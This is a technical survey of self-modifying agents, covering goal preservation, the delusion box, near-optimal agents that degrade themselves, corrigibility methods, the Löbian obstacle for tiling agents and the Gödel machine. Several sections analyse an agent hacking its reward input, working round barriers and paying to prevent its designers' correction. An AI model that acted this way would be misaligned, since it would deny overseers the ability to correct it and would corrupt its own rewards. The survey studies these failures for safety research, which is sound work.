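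Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent with a realistic value function never modifies itself if it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. They point out that under Hibbard's condition the result also holds for ignorant agents, because an agent that sees no difference between successors never sees a strict improvement.

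The agent in Hibbard's result can still improve its predictions by looking back at its history, which ordinary belief updating already does without self-modification. Hibbard explains that the agent can't evaluate a better model of the environment by looking forward, since it would have to use its old model to do so.

### Altering the evidence instead of the goal

The chess program's utility is the reward it receives. If it can hack the game server to report a win at every step, the hack is worth up to 10 by the original utility function, and the realistic agent will prefer it to honest play. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers changes to the utility function but not changes to the percepts that go into it.

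In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model such hacks as a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. A reinforcement learner that would otherwise expect an average reward of $\bar r$ will use the box by the time it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box's existence. For our chess program, with $\bar r = 0.5$, this threshold is two thirds.

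Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the environment, which it has to infer from what it observes. In one of his examples, the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its last action matches a hidden variable that it can observe only while the box is off. With the box off, it can predict the variable on three steps out of four and must guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. With the box on, it averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. Hibbard gives two small worked examples, not a general proof. He also notes that an agent in a fully predictable environment would have no reason to keep observing once it had an accurate model.

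### What the agent has to know

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent knows the map from names to policies, so it knows exactly what each rewrite would do. This is a strong assumption. The chess program could lose its goal, even with the right value function, if it mistook the fatal command for an ordinary move. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption, so that agents would have to learn which actions modify them and how.

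In a comment on the LessWrong post *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a reader writes that an agent that starts without a good model of self-modification would very probably replace itself with something useless. Having the successor's complete source code would help the agent evaluate the change but would not be enough, because the realistic value function requires the successor's expected utility over the whole future. A simulation covers only a limited number of steps, and no method predicts the behaviour of every program.

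The environment must also be indifferent to the agent's code. Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their utility functions, and modification-independence excludes all of them:

- The agent's utility may depend on its stored utility function. Omohundro's example is an agent that values the time for which the function stored inside it equals zero. It does best by overwriting that function.
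- The utility function may take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile.
- The agent may gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing this to its opponents, because a credible threat can deter them.

The last exception seems the most important in practice, since it requires only that others can inspect the agent and react to what they find. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied agents whose environment can read their code but not change it, and introduced a test called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the test as offering the agent an extremely high reward if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts if the offer is genuine. With our numbers, suppose that a genuine offer pays 1 a step for ever, which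 is worth 10, and a false one pays nothing. The chess program can earn 5 by playing, so it should accept if it thinks the offer is more likely than not to be genuine.

In their 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent. The agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy that will actually run. They observe that for any given agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. An agent that knew it was in such an environment would have good reason to become almost any other agent. The case for staying the same therefore doesn't hold for every rational agent, because it depends on an environment that responds to what the agent does and not to which program it is.

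### Agents that fall slightly short of optimal

Theorem 16 also requires perfect maximisation. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an agent that is only nearly perfect can make very harmful changes to itself.

They consider an agent whose first choice has a value within $\epsilon$ of the best available. The expected value of continuing from step $t$, compared with what $\pi_1$ would achieve from the same point, can then fall short by as much as

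$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The reason is discounting, which makes a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ count as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when seen from the start. The agent's error at the start is at most $\epsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, capped at the total utility available. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.29 at step 11 and about 0.91 at step 22. By step 45 it reaches the cap, which is 10.

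Their worst case is a chain of policies, each of which installs the next. With these numbers, the first 44 policies take the good action, which earns 1, and all policies from step 45 onward take the bad action, which earns 0. Discounted to step 1, the total loss is only $0.9^{44} \times 10$, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error. With heavier discounting, the agent can lose all its reward sooner, by step 6 if $\gamma = 0.5$.

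Even without rewriting itself, an agent with a single fixed policy could act well for 44 steps and badly afterwards, since policies may depend on the whole history. Tětek and colleagues have in mind a comparison with an agent that chooses afresh at every step, each time within $\epsilon$ of the best. Such an agent never loses more than $\epsilon$ from any point onwards. Self-modification is dangerous here because the agent can discard the procedure that kept its choices nearly optimal, and then only the first choice is sure to be good.

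Whether the collapse matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care as little about step 45 as the discount factor implies, they have lost less than 0.1. But if they added the discount factor to make planning easier and care about the long run, they have lost nearly everything.

Other imperfections are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that maximise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. These agents lose value, but no more than they would without the ability to rewrite themselves, and the possible loss doesn't grow with time. By their own lights they are optimal, so they never install a successor that they consider worse. If the utility function is off by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For a belief whose probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon$, it is at most

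$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, these bounds are 0.2 and about 1.65, out of a possible 10. Small errors in belief can matter a lot because they compound over the steps of a prediction.

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero in the main result of Tětek and colleagues gives a shorter proof of Theorem 16. They add that the theorem then holds only "almost surely", meaning it may fail after percepts of probability zero. This correction seems unnecessary, since both papers assume every percept has positive probability.

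These are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect agent will decay this way. Their model lets the agent make any change at any time, with nobody to correct it. They leave open whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own fallibility would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Such reasoning would also be subject to error, so it might not help much.

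### When the first utility function is wrong

A realistic agent protects its initial utility function. Suppose the designers of the chess program want to install a new utility function that makes it sometimes let beginners win. The corrected program would score only 0.2 a step by the old utility function. The current program therefore values being corrected after the current step at $0.5 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.3$, and carrying on unchanged at 5. It would give up as much as 2.7 to prevent the correction, which is more than the value of five steps of play. Theorem 16 covers only changes that the agent makes itself, but the same calculation applies to changes made by other people, and Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction as the main risk of the realistic design.

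Omohundro doubted that simple barriers would stop an agent from modifying itself. If self-modification serves the agent's goals, the agent will look for ways around the barriers. Even an agent with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code could build another agent to do the forbidden computations.

Researchers have therefore tried to change the incentive. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes methods that adjust an agent's rewards so that it does not try to influence some event, or acts as if the event were certain or impossible. The event might be a shutdown or a change to its reward function. If the chess program received a bonus of 2.7 for being corrected, the bonus would exactly cancel its loss, and the program would no longer gain by preventing the correction. A larger bonus would give it a reason to provoke a correction.

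*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves a more general result by giving a procedure that turns any goal of a certain basic type into a version that accepts updates. Under a stated condition, an agent with the new goal can do as well by the original goal as before, until an update arrives. The designers would have to install this version at the outset, though, because an agent that already had the original goal and could avoid updates would count the switch as a loss.

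Learning raises a similar difficulty. If the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent finds out what people want, a realistic agent will judge those changes by its first utility function and may modify itself to stop learning. One way to avoid this is to put the learning inside a single fixed function. Utility functions take whole histories as input, so the chess program's could score each game by the latest instructions in its history. New instructions would then change what the program should do without changing its utility function. The program would still have a reason to interfere with the instructions if easier ones would give it a higher score.

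Self-modification can also threaten exploration, the practice of trying unpromising actions to learn from them. Everitt and colleagues note that common exploration methods lower expected utility as the agent currently estimates it, so a realistic agent may remove them and remain stuck with a false model of the world.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) develops this worry for learning systems that can edit what they can represent, how they update and which edits they accept. Edits that raise a system's immediate or expected performance can reduce its ability to learn later. For example, if its capacity grows without constraint, it may no longer be able to generalise from a limited amount of corrective feedback to new cases. A perfect realistic agent would count lost learning against an edit when that learning would have served its utility function. But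 it has no such reason to preserve its ability to learn that the utility function was wrong.

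## Proving that a successor can be trusted

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent knows exactly what every possible successor would do, but an agent that wants a more capable successor can't know this. If a chess program could work out every move of a stronger program, it could play just as well by making those moves itself. The agent therefore has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as its goals and the way it chooses, without predicting its individual actions. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

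In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent could base this trust on proof. Their agents approve building very similar agents with similar goals, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design fails because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

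### An agent that acts only on proof

A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for deducing theorems, written so that a program can check any proof. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a theory of the whole numbers. The set theory ZFC is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a suggester, a verifier, and a fallback action for every observation. The suggester proposes an action $a$ together with a proof, in some theory $T$, that $a$ has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes $a$. Otherwise, it takes the fallback.

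Suppose a thermostat works this way and its fallback is to wait. Its suggester can be clever and unreliable, because if $T$ is sound, no action worse than waiting has a valid proof. We can see this without knowing what the suggester will propose. The question is whether the agent can use the same argument about a successor with the same design.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Proofs are finite texts, and numbers can encode texts, so a theory of arithmetic $T$ can express facts about its own proofs. The formula $\Box P$ states that $T$ proves $P$.

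Gödel's theorems of 1931 cover theories that are consistent, have axioms a program can list, and contain enough arithmetic. Grigoryan (2026), in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, starts from this scope before turning to self-improving agents. The second theorem is that no such theory proves its own consistency. Löb's theorem is more general:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

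By Löb's theorem, a theory $T$ proves "if $P$ is provable in $T$, then $P$" ($\Box P \to P$) only when it proves $P$ itself, although the statement seems harmless to add. If $P$ is "0 = 1", the statement is equivalent to the consistency of $T$, which gives Gödel's second theorem that a consistent $T$ cannot prove its own consistency.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for any statements $A$ and $B$:

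- If $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ proves $\Box A$.
- $T$ proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$.
- $T$ proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$.

It also needs a self-referential sentence. By the method of the quine, in which a template fills its own gap, we can construct a sentence $\psi$ for which $T$ proves

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to P)$$

Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$. Then $T$ also proves each of the following:

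1. $\Box\psi \to \Box(\Box\psi \to P)$, from the definition of $\psi$ and the first two facts.
2. $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box P)$, from line 1 and the second fact.
3. $\Box\psi \to \Box P$, from line 2, because $\Box\psi$ implies $\Box\Box\psi$ by the third fact.
4. $\Box\psi \to P$, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. $\psi$, because line 4 is what $\psi$ is equivalent to.
6. $\Box\psi$, from line 5 and the first fact.
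7. $P$, from lines 4 and 6.

### Where the approval fails

Let the agent consider building a successor that has its own suggester, its own fallback and a verifier that uses a theory $T'$. To approve the successor, the agent needs a proof in $T$ that building it is at least as good as the agent's present fallback. Slightly simplified, the argument that Fallenstein and Soares try to carry out in $T$ goes like this:

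1. The value of building the successor is the average, over everything it might observe next, of the value of the action it would then take.
2. If the successor always took its fallback action, this average would be at least the value of the agent's present fallback.
3. The successor's code allows only two kinds of action: its fallback, and actions for which it has found a proof in $T'$ that they are at least as good as its fallback.
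4. If $T'$ proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, then it really is.
5. So whatever the successor observes, its action is at least as good as its fallback.
6. So building the successor is at least as good as the agent's present fallback.

Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment, and the agent establishes step 3 by reading the successor's code. The argument would give the agent the kind of trust it needs, because it doesn't require predicting any of the successor's actions, but it fails at step 4.

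Suppose the successor uses the same theory, so that $T' = T$, and let $P$ be the statement that heating at 40 degrees is at least as good as waiting. Step 4 requires $T$ to prove $\Box P \to P$, and by Löb's theorem $T$ then proves $P$. The same holds for every other action and every observation, so $T$ would prove that no action is worse than the fallback, and the verifier would accept anything. If $T$ is sound and some actions are worse than the fallback, $T$ cannot prove step 4.

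The obstacle arises when a successor will act on proofs the agent has not seen. If the agent has a particular proof in front of it, it can check that proof without having to trust proofs in general. It can also approve a successor whose behaviour it can analyse directly, such as a faster program for the same thermostat rule.

One remedy is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, let $T_1$ be ZFC plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true (strictly, one such axiom for each formula), and define $T_2$, $T_3$ and so on in the same way. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then prove step 4 for a successor that uses $T_6$. If we accept a standard strengthening of ZFC, all these theories are consistent. But that successor can approve only a successor that uses $T_5$ or a weaker theory in the sequence, so after at most seven rewrites the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve another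 successor this way. Starting with $T_{1000}$ would only postpone this, and each generation would still be able to prove less than the one before.

### The procrastination paradox

Simply giving the agent the missing trust leads to a different failure. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice again. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that someone will press it eventually. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

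The formal version follows the six steps above, with the agent's unchanged later self as the successor and pressing the button as the fallback. If step 4 holds for $T' = T$, the agent can prove that waiting is as good as pressing. Each generation's confidence that the button will be pressed depends on the next generation's confidence, and none of them presses it.

An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. This makes the obstacle look like more than a technical nuisance, since a solution has to let the agent trust good successors without letting it put things off for ever.

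### Do limits on proof length help?

Löb's theorem, as stated above, allows proofs of any length, but a real program would search only up to some limit. Write $\Box_n P$ for "$T$ proves $P$ in at most $n$ characters". For any fixed $n$, a theory $T$ like PA proves $\Box_n P \to P$. If a proof of $P$ that short exists, $T$ proves $P$ and so proves the implication. If none exists, $T$ can prove that by checking every text of at most $n$ characters, and the implication again follows. With 50 symbols and a limit of only 100 characters, there are about $10^{170}$ texts to check. Cleverer arguments can be much shorter, but an agent would like one short argument that covers every limit.

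Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that rules this out. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$, and let $f$ be a computable function that grows fast enough. If

$$T \text{ proves that } \Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k) \text{ for all } k$$

then there is a number $\hat{k}$ such that $T$ proves $p(k)$ for all $k > \hat{k}$.

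"Fast enough" means faster than $\mathcal{E}(c\log k)$ for every constant $c$, where $\mathcal{E}(n)$ bounds the length of the proof $T$ needs to show that a given proof of length $n$ exists. For proof systems designed for easy checking, Critch expects $\mathcal{E}(n)$ to be roughly proportional to $n$, so any function that outgrows the logarithm is fast enough. The logarithm appears because writing $k$ takes about $\log_2 k$ binary digits, or 333 digits for $k = 10^{100}$. Applying a general proof to this $k$ adds a few hundred characters, while the proofs that the agent would then trust could be up to $10^{100}$ characters long.

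In the thermostat's case, let $p(k)$ be the claim that heating at 40 degrees is at least as good as waiting for a successor that searches for proofs up to $k$ characters long. A general proof that such successors are trustworthy would include $\Box_k\,p(k) \to p(k)$ for all $k$. Since $k$ grows much faster than its logarithm, $T$ would then prove $p(k)$, which is false, for every large enough $k$. Capping proof length therefore doesn't remove the obstacle, at least for a short general argument. An agent could still approve a successor with a much lower cap than its own, but then each generation would again be weaker than the last, this time in the length of the proofs it can search.

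The bounded theorem can also be used to show that two programs will cooperate. Critch considers programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within $k$ characters, that the other cooperates. Otherwise it defects. When such a program plays its own copy, both cooperate if $k$ is large enough, because their rule makes "if there is a short proof that we cooperate, then we cooperate" provable, and the bounded theorem then implies that they do cooperate. This is counterintuitive because it seems that each would wait for the other and both would defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, none of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

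### Trusting only some kinds of statement

The agent may not need to trust everything that its successor proves. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is right about statements of the form

$$\text{for every } m,\ \psi(k,m)$$

where a program can decide $\psi(k,m)$ for any given numbers $k$ and $m$. A typical case is "up to time $m$, the AI does not destroy the world", in a world that a program could simulate. An agent that uses $T_0$ can approve a successor that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_2$, and the sequence never ends.

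Statements of this kind claim that something never goes wrong. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, so the theories may not trust one another about it. The restriction still allows an agent to compare actions by discounted utility, because Fallenstein and Soares show that such comparisons can be put in the required form. Suppose we want to compare action $a$ with the fallback over the whole future. For any two cut-off times, we credit $a$ with the highest possible utility at every step after the first, and credit the fallback with zero utility after the second. Action $a$ is at least as good as the fallback exactly when its total is at least as high for every choice of cut-offs. A program can check the comparison for given cut-offs, provided that the utilities and discount factors are computable rational numbers.

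This seems the most promising of the proof-based approaches, because it allows any number of rewrites and keeps a recognisable standard of success. However, it only works for goals that can be expressed as discounted utility, so it doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't care how soon someone presses the button.

### Counting a proof as permission

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a machine that is allowed to perform an action once it has verified a sentence $A$. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine now knows $\Box A$, that $A$ is provable, but it does not know $A$, so it is not allowed to act. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. If the proof is astronomically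 long and the machine has only a short argument that the proof exists, it may never be able to act.

We could also let the machine act when it proves $\Box A$. That solves both of these cases but not some others. The machine might prove "$A$ or $\Box A$" without being able to prove either part. Or the action might require a general statement, "$A(n)$ for every $n$", when the machine can prove only that each instance is provable. No consistent theory that contains PA can always derive the general statement from the provability of each instance. For example, such a theory proves that for each number $n$ there is a proof that $n$ does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, but the general statement is the theory's own consistency, which it can't prove.

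Weaver therefore adds a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The machine can infer "$A$ is assertible" from $A$, but has no axiom for inferring $A$ from "$A$ is assertible". The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and a new licensing rule lets the machine act on "$A$ is assertible" in any way it could act on $A$. This resolves all four cases. Weaver also proves that if the original axioms are true, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that such a sentence is assertible.

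One drawback is that the machine cannot assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. A more important one is that the machine still does not conclude $A$ from the assistant's report. Its designers decided that the report is good enough to act on and wrote that decision into the licence.

Weaver points out that delegation is harder, because the first agent then has to vouch for every judgement that the second might make. One option is to let the second agent look for proofs but take no actions, which turns it back into the assistant. To let it act, Weaver gives each agent a slightly different licence. The first may act if it proves that the goal will be assertible $\kappa_1$ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on), the second needs $\kappa_2$ times over, and the constants satisfy

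$$\kappa_1 = \kappa_2 + 1,\quad \kappa_2 = \kappa_3 + 1,\quad \ldots$$

The first agent can prove that if the second acts, it will be assertible that the goal is assertible $\kappa_2$ times over. Counting the outer "assertible", the goal is then assertible $\kappa_1$ times over, so the first agent may activate the second. In the same way, the second may activate a third, and so on.

Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever. Every finite part of the list of equations is consistent, so the whole list is too, but the constants then have no definite values. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard one. These licences also don't seem to prevent every agent from delegating to the next, as with the button, because the countdown has no end.

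### Changing what the agent has to prove

Another way around the obstacle is to require something other than a proof that the successor is safe. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post by the LessWrong user cousin_it, uses a toy problem in which a program X is asked either whether it wants some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose code it receives, as its successor. X is a winner if it takes the chocolate, as does every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on. X can find out whether PA proves any given statement.

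If X accepts only programs that PA proves to be winners, it is a winner but does not accept itself. The post's next rule is modelled on Critch's cooperating programs: X accepts Y if PA proves the statement $P$, "if X is a winner, so is Y". X now accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. By definition, any program that a winner accepts is also a winner, so "X accepts Y" implies $P$. Since X accepts Y exactly when PA proves $P$, PA proves $\Box P \to P$. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $P$, even when Y is a program that refuses chocolate.

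The rule that works is to accept Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X can. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses it, and so on. X can't lose in one step, because it always takes the chocolate. So if PA is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two, and the same argument extends to any number of steps. Löb's theorem doesn't undermine this rule, because if X can't lose in $n+1$ steps and accepts Y, the definition guarantees only that Y can't lose in $n$ steps, while the rule requires that Y can't lose in $n+1$.

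X accepts itself, modified versions of itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. It proves only that these programs are no worse than X, not that they are unconditionally safe, so if X had a flaw, its successors could have the same flaw. The argument that X is a winner assumes that PA is sound, and only somebody outside the system can supply that assumption.

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, changes the definition of safety instead. Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that are *provably* good:

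$$g(Y) \leftrightarrow Y \text{ takes the chocolate, and } \Box g(Z) \text{ for every } Z \text{ that } Y \text{ accepts}$$

The definition refers to itself only inside a claim about provability, so quining makes it legitimate. Payor's program takes the chocolate and accepts Y if $\Box g(Y)$. To accept itself, it needs a proof that $\Box g(Z)$ holds for every $Z$ it accepts. This proof is trivial because the program accepts $Z$ only when $\Box g(Z)$ holds. The agent shows in advance that a safety proof will exist for every later successor, without having to show in advance that all those proofs are correct.

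As Payor says, the idea is at least 13 years old and brittle. The program rejects a successor that accepts $Z$ on a proof that $g(Z)$ is provable, because it can't infer $\Box g(Z)$ from $\Box\Box g(Z)$. A commenter worried that many predicates might satisfy the definition, so that agents using different ones would distrust each other, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all such predicates are provably equivalent.

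The method is also risky for other kinds of goal. Suppose a program is good if it presses the button now or hands over to a successor that is provably good. A program that always hands over to itself is then good exactly when it is provably good, so $T$ proves $\Box g \to g$, where $g$ is the statement that the program is good. By Löb's theorem $T$ proves $g$, so the program counts as good although it never presses the button. Payor's definition works for the chocolate because every generation has to take the chocolate.

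### Degrees of belief instead of proofs

An agent could also hold beliefs of varying strength about mathematical statements, including statements about its own beliefs. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász studied agents of this kind at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, in November 2012, and released a draft paper the following year. Their obstacle was Tarski's theorem of 1936, by which no consistent theory of this strength can define truth for its own sentences. They replaced truth with a probability $P$ and required that, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

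$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

The corner brackets mark the sentence's code number. The agent is certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not of their exact values. This imprecision avoids the liar paradox. Take a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to "the probability of $G$ is less than 0.5". If $P(G)$ were 0.4, the agent would be certain that it was below 0.5 and therefore certain of $G$, so $P(G)$ would be 1. If $P(G)$ were 0.6, the agent would be certain that $G$ was false, so $P(G)$ would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. At that value, the agent knows that $P(G)$ is between 0.499 and 0.501, but not whether it is below 0.5.

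The researchers proved that such a $P$ exists, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The proof does not give a way to compute $P$. It also leaves part of the problem of trust unsolved because, according to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, keeps all-or-nothing belief but weakens the logic. If the three facts above hold for knowledge or belief, the proof of Löb's theorem also works there. For knowledge, the third fact is positive introspection, which means that whoever knows something knows that they know it. The most common logics of knowledge also have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If such a logic allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence,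 including false ones. The standard logic of belief fails similarly, because it requires consistent beliefs but the theorem implies that the agent believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. This blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. In the stronger logic, an agent never believes something while also believing that it doesn't know it.

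But that isn't enough to make the logics consistent if they admit the self-referential sentences they are meant to handle. Both keep the axiom that knowledge is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Take a sentence $\sigma$ that is equivalent to "the agent does not know $\sigma$". If the agent knew $\sigma$, then $\sigma$ would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know $\sigma$. This proves $\sigma$, so by the rule the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. Philosophers call this the knower paradox, and it does not use positive introspection. The belief half of the logics avoids this argument because it has no axiom that beliefs are true. But without such an axiom, an agent has no general reason to trust a successor's beliefs.

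### Agents that do not act on proof

The obvious objection to all this work is that real agents, including people and most software, rarely prove anything before they act. Fallenstein and Soares accept that their model is unrealistic and that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But they argue that logic suits questions about source code, which an agent has to examine when it considers a successor. They expect self-improving systems to use some kind of formal reasoning whenever they need very high confidence in a property of a successor's code.

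The reply is correct but incomplete, because the proofs in their model are about more than code. They compare expected utilities, and the definition of expected utility contains essentially all of the agent's knowledge of its environment. Even a flawless proof about a successor is therefore only as reliable as that definition. The case for proof is stronger for properties of the code alone, such as never overwriting a certain file.

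Fallenstein and Soares also argue that the problems extend beyond formal proof. The reasoning about the button applies to any agent that trusts its successor's judgement enough, however that trust arises, and the paradox reappeared when probabilities replaced proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport are more hopeful about probability in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

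A commenter on Payor's post suggested accepting a small risk in each generation, as long as the risks shrink fast enough. If the chance of failure is at most 0.5 per cent in the first generation, 0.25 per cent in the second, and keeps halving after that, the probability that no generation ever fails is at least 99 per cent. Payor agreed that realistic agents may well need high probabilities instead of certainty, but asked why anyone should trust the probabilities. The best answer Payor knew of was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, but an agent would need to rely on its probabilities at the moment it hands over to its successor.

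## Checking a proposed change to the code

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change to an agent. The verifiers in the previous section were gates that required a proof, and a set of software tests with a pass mark is also a gate. A gate can go wrong by accepting a change that makes the agent worse or by rejecting one that would have improved it. Requiring a proof protects against bad changes but also rejects many good ones.

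### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a computer that rewrites its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The initial software has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. Besides ordinary mathematics and probability theory, the machine stores axioms that describe:

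- how each instruction changes the contents of its memory
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting
- whatever its designers know about the environment
- the utility function
- the initial software itself, including the proof searcher

The software can contain its own description without an infinite regress, for the same reason that a quine can. The utility function is typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. Looking for proofs takes time in which the machine could have been earning rewards, so the utility function also reflects those lost rewards.

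The searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those with a higher prior probability $P(w)$. In phase $i$ it runs every program $w$ whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^iP(w)$ steps. A program with probability 1/8 gets its first step in phase 3 and 1,024 steps in phase 13. Such a program can also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*. The search succeeds when it produces a proof of a statement of this form:

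$$u(\text{run } \textit{switchprog} \text{ at time } t_1) > u(\text{carry on as before at time } t_1)$$

The time $t_1$ has to be slightly in the future because checking takes time. If $t_1$ hasn't passed yet, the machine waits for it and then runs *switchprog*. This program may overwrite anything, even the proof searcher, except a few parts reserved by the hardware, such as the clock.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, meaning that making it now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because carrying on as before includes every rewrite the machine would later find and make, so a rewrite that beats carrying on also beats waiting for any of those. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and gains 1 unit of utility per step. A rewrite that takes 100 steps and then yields 2 per step gives a total of 1,800, compared with 1,000 for no rewrite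 at all. But if the searcher would find a different rewrite 50 steps from now, which also takes 100 steps and then yields 3 per step, waiting gives 50 + 850 × 3 = 2,600. The statement that the first rewrite beats carrying on is then false, so true axioms can't prove it.

"Optimal" is relative to the machine's current axioms, utility function and searcher. A far better program may exist that this searcher would never find. The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true, since a consistent theory can still contain false claims about the environment.

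Because of this caution, the machine ignores every improvement it can't prove. The comparison covers all later rewrites, and Löb's theorem blocks any proof that needs the general assumption that whatever the axioms prove is true. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. That might be easy if a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one, so it keeps to its first goal as firmly as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues do.

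### Why no gate is both sound and complete

Moser and colleagues use a very simple score to determine whether a cleverer gate could accept every good change and still reject every bad one. A program $p$ has the score $J(p) = 1$ if it stops on input 0 with output 1, and $J(p) = 0$ otherwise. Replacing $p$ with $q$ is an improvement if $J(q) > J(p)$. The gate $V$ reads the text of both programs, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept $q$ or 0 to reject it. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement.

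Their Theorem 1 states that no such gate is both. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. By the recursion theorem there is a program $q$ that runs the gate on its own text and then does the opposite of what the gate decides:

$$\varphi_q(0) = 1 - V(p,q)$$

Since $V$ always finishes, so does $q$. If $V$ accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no improvement, so $V$ is not sound. If $V$ rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so $V$ is not complete.

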